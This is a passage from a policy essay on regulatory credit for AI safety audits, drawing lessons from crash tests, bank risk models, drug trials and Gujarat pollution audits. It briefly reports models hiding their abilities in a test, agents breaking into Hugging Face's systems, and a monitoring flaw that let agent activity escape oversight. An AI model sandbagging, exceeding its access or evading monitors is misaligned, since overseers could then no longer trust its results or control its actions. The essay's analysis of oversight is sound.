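Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, ran the small overlap crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs rated good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did equally well (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016). Three others earned the second-best rating, two were rated marginal and the Toyota RAV4 was rated poor (Gardner Business Media, *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side*).

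Carmakers neglected the passenger side, which the test didn't cover, but this wasn't gaming, because their work on the driver's side made drivers safer. Seven SUVs are a small sample, and it made sense to begin with the driver, because every car on the road has one and the passenger seat is often empty. But a buyer who assumed a good rating covered the whole front of the car would have been wrong about most of these models.

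IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that drivers of cars with a good rating are 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor rating. Small overlap crashes had accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good on the older test. If the design change made for the new test helped only in those crashes, it would have to prevent roughly half of the deaths in them to produce a 12 per cent fall overall. That is a lot to expect from one change, so some of the difference may come from other safety features or from the kind of people who buy these cars. IIHS also has an interest in showing that its programme works, but its finding is based on road deaths, which manufacturers cannot stage.

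In 2017, IIHS also began to rate the passenger's side, and a car now needs good protection on both sides to win its top award (Gardner Business Media, *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test*). None of the first midsize cars it rated had a poor or marginal structure on the passenger's side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Midsize cars may have been better than small SUVs all along, so this doesn't prove that the announcement of a new test improved them.

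### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Capital is expensive, so banks want to hold less of it. International rules known as Basel II let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate reduces the loan's risk weight, which reduces the capital the bank needs. At the basic rate of 8 per cent, a €100 loan with a risk weight of 100 per cent needs €8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50 per cent needs €4.

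This arrangement resembles AI regulation more closely than the others, because the company that gains from a low measured risk also measures it. German banks moved to the new system at different times, so researchers could compare loans under the models with loans under the older, fixed rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or 50 to 100 defaults per 10,000 loans. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the fixed rules, but had lower risk weights.

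Bad forecasting could explain part of this, since a model built on data from calm years will fail to predict a crisis. Two other findings point towards gaming. Interest rates were higher on the loans made under the models, which suggests that the banks recognised the risk when setting the price. (Similarly, an AI developer would reveal that it recognised a risk if it reported a low risk to the regulator but kept the model off its own sensitive systems.) In the published version of the study, Behn and colleagues (2022) also report that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain, and there is no obvious reason why honest mistakes would follow that pattern.

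The reform also had the unintended effect of helping large banks at the expense of smaller ones. In a summary of their early results, Behn and colleagues concluded that total credit risk had risen, although the reform was meant to reduce it.

In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed to limit how much capital a bank could save with its own models. Let $W_m$ be the bank's risk-weighted lending according to its models, and $W_s$ the figure under the standard rules. The bank's requirement depends on

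$$\max(W_m,\; 0.725\,W_s).$$

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard rules and €50 billion under its own models. At 8 per cent, it would need €8 billion of capital under the standard rules, €4 billion under its models alone, and €5.8 billion under its models with the floor. The floor limits the reward for a low estimate without anyone having to prove the estimate wrong. But it has no effect on a bank that understates its risk by too little to reach the floor, and it takes some of the benefit from a bank whose loans really are as safe as it estimates. Countries have been slow to put the floor into force, so there is little evidence yet on how banks respond.

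Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, find that banks have less room to exploit their models when there is more distance between them and their supervisors. They favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to total lending, regardless of risk. Under a leverage ratio, a bank has no reason to understate a loan's risk, but it also gets no credit for making safer loans. A regulator that relied on this ratio alone would make risky loans relatively more attractive.

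Many borrowers default every year, so researchers could check the banks' estimates against actual defaults within a few years. An AI developer's estimate that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without anyone ever finding out.

### Heart drugs that improved the indicator

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. It seemed reasonable that suppressing the beats with a drug would prevent some of these deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. That approval was for a more dangerous rhythm disorder, so it was not based on the theory about extra beats.

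The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing the theory in 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomized only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Every patient in the main comparison had therefore already shown the improvement that the indicator was supposed to measure.

The trial stopped two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90 per cent of treated patients and 95 per cent of those on the placebo were alive at one year. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine,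 until 1991, when it stopped that early too because of excess deaths.

Nobody had manipulated the heart readings, and the drugs did suppress the extra beats. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs harmed patients in some other way that the trial couldn't identify. An independent auditor who repeated every measurement would have confirmed the readings, and could have found the mistake only by comparing deaths.

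A safety evaluation could mislead in the same way if training removed only the misconduct that testers can see.

Other medical indicators work well. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of blood pressure. Several large trials showed that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a company with a new blood pressure drug needs to show only that the drug lowers blood pressure. Regulators gave credit for this indicator after researchers had checked it against the outcome.

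### Cancer drugs approved early

The FDA can approve a drug before trials have confirmed that it helps patients. Under accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves an indicator that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs, the indicator is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

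*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) counted 129 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023, each for one use of one drug. More than five years had passed since 46 of these approvals.

| Result after more than five years | Approvals (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Later trials showed longer life or better quality of life | 20 |
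| Later trials showed neither | 19 |
| Results not yet available | 7 |

The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine became permanent without a proven gain in length or quality of life. Across the whole period, only 19 of 48 conversions were based on longer survival. Another 21 were based on the time before the cancer grew, and seven on tumour response, so the FDA often used one indicator to confirm another. One drug received regular approval despite a negative trial.

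These results show how slowly a regulator can take credit back, but they don't show gaming or that half the drugs were useless, since a trial can miss a modest benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers approvals from 1992 to 2022, found that the drug uses that failed stayed approved for a median of 3.8 years. Liu and colleagues report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied.

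Meanwhile, patients take the drugs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, received a drug under accelerated approval. About 30,000 (17 per cent) took one for a use that later lost its approval, but 80 per cent took one for a use that later won regular approval. A drug that may work is often worth the risk for a patient with months to live.

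*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for the scheme. It compared patients' outcomes in ordinary care and found better results for most of the early-approved drugs it studied than for existing treatments. Three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and patients who get a new drug may differ from those who don't. The evidence is therefore weaker than a randomised trial's, though such trials are hard to run for rare cancers.

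The case for early approval is weaker for AI than for drugs. Cancer patients accept the risk of a drug because they hope to benefit from it, but a dangerous model may harm people who never used it. A drug is also still the same molecule four years after approval, whereas developers replace their models within months, so a confirmatory study could easily finish after the model it tested has left the market.

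### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most useful experiment for understanding AI audits took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. A good report helped the plant avoid fines, closure or the loss of its water and electricity.

The formal rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the readings. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

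Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and assigned half at random to four changes:

- The experiment picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
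- A technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

The researchers also arranged surprise checks at some of the plants that kept the old system. There, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, and similar clustering in AI test results would also be suspicious. The four changes cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points.

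Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported higher readings at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and most of the fall came from the plants with the highest readings. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants that greatly exceed the limit. Accurate audits might have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

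The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but it doesn't come from random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The main difference for AI is how easily a second team can check a result. In the experiment, a second agency could return to the same pipe and measure the same pollutant within weeks. Checking an AI evaluation would be harder if the developer had updated the model or if the two teams differed in their skill at elicitation.

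### What went with real improvement

The table leaves out the medicines, whose problem was the choice of indicator and not the conduct of the test.

| Case | Did the tester depend on the company? | Could the company predict the conditions? | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes | Yes | Emissions far above the limit |
| European fuel ratings | Yes | Yes | About a third of the improvement appeared |
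| Driver-side crash test | No | Yes | Fewer drivers died, but passengers often had less protection |
| German banks' models | Yes | Yes | More defaults than the banks predicted |
| Gujarat, old audits | Yes | Yes | Many plants broke the limit with a clean report |
| Gujarat, new audits | No | No, for the surprise checks | Honest reports and less pollution |

Gaming was worst where the tester depended on the company and the company knew exactly what the test would involve. But these industries differ in many other ways, so comparisons within each case are better evidence than comparisons between cases. The evidence from Gujarat is the strongest because plants were assigned to the new system at random. Gaming also grew with the reward. Banks with more to gain understated their risk more, and European carmakers' ratings diverged from real fuel use only after fines and taxes depended on those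 ratings.

The crash test shows that a predictable test can still work. Every manufacturer knew the speed, barrier and angle, but the practical way to pass was to build a car that protected the driver in that crash. A laboratory fuel test is much easier to game with tape and hard tyres. For AI, this favours tests that a model can pass only if it has the safety property being tested. One example is a test in which determined attackers with full access must fail to get dangerous help. A test of whether the model gives the right answers about safety is closer to the fuel test.

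Independent testing wasn't enough to protect passengers, because IIHS had not tested their side of the car. It also wasn't enough for the patients in CAST, where the indicator itself was wrong. In both cases, people found the problem only after measuring something the original test had left out.

These examples all come from fields where researchers could eventually count the harm, and they are well known partly because something went wrong. They can't show how often credit leads to gaming in general. Cases where the indicator worked, like blood pressure, attract less attention, and some successful gaming has presumably never been discovered.

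AI regulators could make similar checks for common harms, such as fraud or leaks of private data, by comparing test scores with what happens to users. They have no such record of outcomes for an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control. A regulator could copy every reform from Gujarat, get honest and accurate test results on those risks, and still not know whether the results track the danger any better than the heartbeats did.

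## Who should test, and what evidence should count

Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them. AI developers still choose their outside testers, often help fund them, and negotiate the terms of each test in private. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes don't disclose who did the testing.

### Choosing and paying the tester

Utah is now facing the same problem. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, state representative Doug Fiefia said that Utah lawmakers were weighing whether to require AI audits and looking for a way to keep them honest when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Fiefia thought the public strongly supported mandatory audits, but lawmakers wanted to introduce them without expanding government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers,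 who heads a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers first need to define what an audit measures and which standards apply.

Schruers is right that an auditor without a standard can offer little more than an opinion. But a precise standard doesn't stop a company from hiring the most lenient firm that applies it, so Utah would have to solve both problems.

California's SB 813 bans audit fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support this principle but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or access to the next model after a bad report. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. An insurer has good reason to want accurate results because it pays when things go wrong. But it pays only up to the policy limit, so it gains little from searching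 for dangers that could cause much larger losses. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of these payment arrangements, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

A levy would probably be affordable. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more. If ten developers each had two such audits a year, the levy would need to raise about $20 million. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $2 million, or 0.4 per cent. A small public office could collect the money and assign the auditors, so Utah wouldn't have to employ its own testers.

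Random assignment is harder to arrange than payment. Some testers specialise, as SecureBio does in biological risks and Apollo Research does in deception, so a lottery might have only one or two qualified testers to choose from.

Repeat checks also work better when the developer doesn't choose its auditor. Suppose an auditor expects a lenient report to bring it $500,000 in future work. If a second team repeats one audit in five and catches a false report half the time, the auditor has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, so the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter it. Under random assignment, leniency brings no extra work, so a much smaller penalty is enough. Repeating a fifth of audits would add about a fifth to the total cost. The second team would need a frozen copy of the model and should begin with the same tests, or a difference in skill could look like dishonesty.

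California is also creating a register of AI auditors under another law, AB 1405. The register must be ready before 1 January 2029, when registration becomes mandatory for anyone carrying out the audits the law covers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work.

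### What to pay private regulators for

A government may lack the skill to test advanced models or may move too slowly. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, the government would set safety targets, license private regulators and require every AI company to use one of them. Competition might lead these regulators to invent better tests, or to attract clients by finding no problems. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model how a government could pay the regulators to be careful.

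In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. In the main example, a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a lax regulator never does. Being careful costs 1 unit more than being lax.

The government could pay a bounty, $g$, for catching unsafe behaviour. Alternatively, it could use what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, which means paying every regulator $g$ but taking the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour. With $g = 2$, their formulas give these profits:

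| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A bounty for catching violations rewards regulators for good tests only while companies are reckless. Once a regulator invests in better tests, companies that notice become more careful, so it has no violations to catch and can't recover its investment. It then returns to lax testing, and the companies become reckless again. A bounty also gives regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

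With vigilant incentives, a careful regulator keeps its payment when its tests deter unsafe behaviour. If companies respond to the regulator in this way, careful testing is more profitable when

$$g > \frac{C}{1-p_l^2},$$

where $C$ is the extra cost of careful testing and $p_l$ is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. The square reflects a contest between two companies, both of which the regulator must catch to keep its payment. With $C = 1$ and $p_l = 0$, any payment above 1 is enough. If lax regulators catch half of unsafe companies, the payment must exceed about 1.33.

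Vigilant incentives don't remove complacency. If companies are always safe, a lax regulator earns 2 and a careful one earns 1. In the simulations, some regulators therefore stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return.

A more serious difficulty is that the government has to find the cases the regulators missed, and the model assumes that it always does. Suppose it finds only a share $m$ of them. A lax regulator that never catches anyone then keeps its payment with probability $1-m$, and careful testing is more profitable only if

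$$g > \frac{C}{m}.$$

If the government finds one in ten missed cases, the payment must be more than ten times the extra cost of careful testing. For AI used in fraud, complaints from victims would expose many of the missed cases. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the share of missed cases the government finds, $m$, might be close to zero until the disaster happened, and no affordable payment would be enough.

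Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own strong monitoring, so private regulators could supplement public testers but not replace them. They still prefer a market of private regulators to direct regulation because, in their model, a government tester keeps punishing companies even when the risk is low enough that society would prefer faster progress. They find that this drawback matters much less when most of the harm falls on outsiders, as it would with the most serious AI risks.

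OpenAI has proposed requiring CAISI, a public agency, to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* by the blogger thezvi. A public agency doesn't depend on winning a developer's next contract, though CAISI's recent troubles show that it may depend on politicians.

### What each level of access can establish

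Even an honest tester can draw conclusions only from what it is able to see. Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels make this explicit.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months, mostly through an outside interface | Standard tests found no dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
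| 2 | Months, with some access to the model's internals, company records and staff | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | The company has no large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
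| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit could easily pass a model like those that hid their abilities in UK AISI's game. Level 2 auditors look for this kind of underperformance and can also detect when a company has reported only its best results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The higher price of a level 2 audit is small compared with the value of permission to release a major model, but it also takes much more of the auditors' time.

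If auditors ignored refusals of access, a company could get a better report by withholding its worst evidence than by sharing it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do.

### Assessors inside the company

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which could then largely escape monitoring. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who only sent questions to the finished model would not have found it.

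Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend making such access continuous. Assessors would get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk teams. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and refer serious concerns to the board or another oversight body. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that were only embarrassing. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded assessors.

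Embedded assessors could find out whether monitors cover the most consequential agents, whether staff act on warnings, and whether agents can get round their restrictions. They could also test versions of a model from partway through training. If misconduct rose and then suddenly disappeared, the model might have improved or learned to hide it, and testing only the finished model would not reveal this warning sign.

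However, evaluators working inside a company may still lack the access they need. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The arrangement can also weaken an assessor's independence. People who work beside a company's staff may come to like them, hope for a job there, or worry about losing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, requiring a waiting period before they join a company they assessed, and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. Senior American bank examiners already face a one-year waiting period. The drawback of rotation is that each new assessor has to learn the company's systems. Surprise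 checks would make it harder for a company to prepare a favourable picture, though employees might still censor themselves when an assessor is present.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that, to reassure developers, contracts could let them withdraw before the assessors publish their findings. This would undermine the scheme, because a developer could suppress bad reports and keep good ones, much as companies chose which of their models' leaderboard scores to reveal. A regulator that gives credit for embedded assessment should at least know about every assessment a developer has started.

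Qualified people are scarce as well. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR. Ten developers hosting five assessors each would need 50 people, the upper estimate for METR, and more if assessors rotated. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would assess. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members do so if they disclose it. This is a reasonable compromise while the field is small.

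Developers also have reason to worry about security. Remote access can expose login details, and a thief might be able to use them to copy the model or remove its safeguards. Having assessors work on site with company laptops reduces this risk, but they see more trade secrets. Their contracts therefore need confidentiality rules that don't give the developer control over what they conclude.

### Questions the developer has not seen

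Access doesn't stop developers from training their models on the test. Testers can keep the questions secret and change them between tests, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record every question. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the test. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried protected hardware for this purpose, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

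For now, testers mostly have to write new questions, which takes experts' time and makes results harder to compare. If scores fall on a new test, the models may be weaker or the questions harder. Testers could run an older model on the new questions to find out which. New questions reduce training for the test much more than they reduce evaluation awareness, because a model can still recognise that it is being tested.

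Secret questions can also be unfair, because a developer that fails can't easily show that a question was wrong or that the grader misread an answer. The regulator could publish the topics, scoring formula and pass mark while keeping the questions secret. An independent expert could review disputed answers in confidence, and the tester could drop faulty questions. The developer might still learn a few questions through appeals, but the tester could retire those from later tests.

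The regulator should also ask for results both with and without safeguards, so that a developer can't report only the more flattering set. The main drawback is the security risk, because a capable model without safeguards is the version a thief would most want to steal.

### Stated assumptions and safety cases

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers, but publication and review would still make some weak arguments easier to spot. For example, Google's "safety buffer" works only if a model crosses the alert threshold well before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet justify this kind of assumption robustly, because a warning sign and the dangerous ability might appear together.

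They would halt development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. Since they think several assumptions about autonomous AI can't be justified today, this rule could stop most frontier development. A milder rule would withhold only the credit, so the developer could continue but would still have to meet all the ordinary duties. This is easier to defend as a rule about evidence, but it wouldn't stop a developer whose model was dangerous even with those duties in place.

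A safety case goes further by connecting the assumptions and test results in one argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several types of argument, such as that a model is completely unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the developer's controls are strong enough to prevent one. Unlike a simple pass mark, a safety case requires the developer to explain why a score matters.

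On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Several senior executives would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would also stop automatically if staff did not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.

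These vetoes could stop a reckless project, and reviewing safety before training continues is better than waiting until release. But the executives in that account all work for OpenAI and share its commercial pressures, so their approval is weaker evidence than a review by someone who can publish an objection.

A safety case can also be persuasive but hollow. Suppose a developer claims that three separate barriers prevent a disaster and that each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only

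$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

of the time, or once in 1,000. But perhaps the evidence for all three comes from tests that the model recognised. If the barriers fail in the same situations, the true figure could be as high as one in ten. Every number about the individual barriers would be correct, and the conclusion would be wrong by a factor of 100.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on experience from other safety-critical industries to call for a rethink of the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. One safeguard would be to pay a separate team, with access to the same evidence, to write the strongest case against release. Outside auditors could also check the evidence directly, as they would for most of a safety case at level 2 and for every important part at level 3. Both checks take scarce experts away from other work, so they make most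 sense for the gravest risks.

### When a developer can't rule out a danger

Evidence about a model's abilities will often be inconclusive, so a regulator has to decide who bears the burden of proof. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic used a cautious rule under which a model triggers a threshold if its developers can't rule out the dangerous capability. It later applied the same rule to Claude Opus 4.

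This rule changes how a threshold uses a test score. Let $\hat{K}(s)$ again be the measured capability of model $s$, and let $u$ be the most by which the test might plausibly understate it. The developer must apply the safeguards for threshold $c$ unless

$$\hat{K}(s) + u < c.$$

Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 50. If the test was thorough, $u$ might be 5, so the model's actual level would be at most 55 and it wouldn't need the extra safeguards. If the test was quick and $u$ is 15, the actual level could be as high as 65, so the model would need them. Under a rule that uses only the score, the developer could skip the safeguards in both cases.

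The rule works only if the developer doesn't set $u$ by itself, since it could run a weak test and claim a small margin of error. An outside tester could check the claim by trying to raise the model's score. For some abilities, particularly those an AI might use on its own, nobody may be able to justify a small $u$, and every advanced model would then need the strictest safeguards. That is a drawback, but a developer that can't show that the danger is limited has a weak case for lighter duties.

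OpenAI made a similar choice in December 2025, when it began planning as if new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI*. It thereby gave up the advantage of a low score at the High threshold in its framework. The important questions then became whether the safeguards worked and whether the model had reached the next level, Critical.

Safety precautions became more costly for OpenAI as its models improved. In August 2026, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI reported that stricter security in its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such costs and delays give a developer a strong incentive to conclude that it can rule out a danger.

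By December OpenAI had proposed that all leading developers accept the same burden by showing that they have adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold before they go further. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the first check, which concerns how well people can monitor a model. If developers settle those details themselves, they could accept the burden of proof and still choose a standard that their models already meet.

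## How large credit should be, how long it should last and when it should end

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would have given developers of frontier models a very large legal reward on loose terms. It would have protected them from liability for "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must be caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that acts on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a summary of its test results.

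Illinois bill SB3444 has no pass mark, so a developer could qualify for its protection with poor results, although releasing a model after an alarming test might count as reckless. The protection has no expiry date and does not end after an incident. Better terms would limit how much credit a result earns, what the credit covers and how long it lasts. The bill returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action in its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

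### Matching the reward to the test

To deter developers from gambling on a false pass, a test's false-pass rate $\alpha$ must be no higher than $C/R$, the cost of an attempt divided by the value of the credit. A regulator that can't improve the test can rearrange this condition and limit the reward instead:

$$R \leq \frac{C}{\alpha}.$$

| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Largest credit that still deters, if an attempt costs $2 million |
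|---|---|
| 0.5% | $400 million |
| 1% | $200 million |
| 5% | $40 million |
| 30% | $6.7 million |

Regulators could scale credit to their confidence in an audit, using the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, although those levels are meant to show readers how far to trust an audit, not to set credit. For example, a regulator might slightly reduce a company's fine for a level 1 audit but require at least level 2 before lightening its duties.

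Scaling depends on an estimate of $\alpha$, which regulators often lack for rare or hidden dangers. A cap is cruder but doesn't need this estimate. For example, the law could prevent any test result from cutting a fine by more than a quarter or removing the duty to report incidents. A low cap can also keep credit below $\beta^*$, the level at which gaming becomes worthwhile. In the earlier numerical example, cutting the credit from 1 to 0.5 raises real safety work from 1.11 to 1.5. Since nobody knows $\beta^*$ for a real developer, it makes sense to start with a low cap and raise it only if a separate measure of safety improves along with the scores. But a developer already at the cap gets no more credit for further safety work.

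Credits from different laws can also add up. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would count as complying with the bill if it agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice or signed a testing agreement with a US federal agency. The agreement would have to let the agency test the models, but the models wouldn't have to do well on the tests. One evaluation could bring lighter duties in Europe and immunity in Illinois, so capping the credit in each law would not necessarily limit the total.

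### Versions, dates and stages

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certifying a particular deployment instead of a model. The certificate would depend on the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the controls that can stop it and the purpose it serves. A hospital's certificate for using a model to sort X-rays would not cover using the same model to prescribe drugs.

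SB 3444 is much looser. A developer could skip the protocol and the report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any "material difference" from one it had already evaluated. A developer that examines its new model less closely will foresee fewer differences, so the clause could discourage close examination. A court could decide that the developer should have foreseen more, but only after a disaster had occurred.

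A clearer rule would list the changes that end the credit, such as further training, new tools, weaker safeguards or a release that lets people download the model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2025 draft of SB 813 left this to private certifiers, whose plans had to set technical thresholds for renewing a certificate after an update. The Attorney General could not modify those plans.

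Developers update their models often, and fully retesting every update would be wasteful. Small updates could get a short automatic test instead, provided that the regulator compares each one with the version that outsiders fully tested, not just with the previous update.

An expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption fails, but this works only if somebody discovers the failure. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that an unnoticed change invalidates a model's test result, the chance that the result still holds is 74 per cent after six months and 54 per cent after a year. A regulator might choose six months for such a model and a longer period for one that rarely changes. Credit that ends by default also avoids the slow withdrawals that followed some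 accelerated drug approvals.

The law also has to settle what happens when the tester is late. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law, developers could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of the blueprint, points out that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. If credit expires before a retest is complete, the developer could keep selling the model but resume its ordinary duties until the retest is done. This is hard on a developer that applied in good time, so the regulator should also have a deadline.

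Staged release limits the harm from a false pass. The developer first offers the model to a small group and gets permission to expand access as evidence accumulates. If the first users make 3 million requests without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one failure in a million. A second stage of 30 million requests could then produce up to about 30 failures, and the regulator can decide whether to accept that risk. The calculation assumes that later users resemble the first ones. But developers usually start with trusted customers who don't attack the safeguards, so a first stage without failures is weak evidence about misuse. Staging also stops working once people can download the model, because the developer can't recall the copies or, as Khan notes, observe incidents.

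### After an incident

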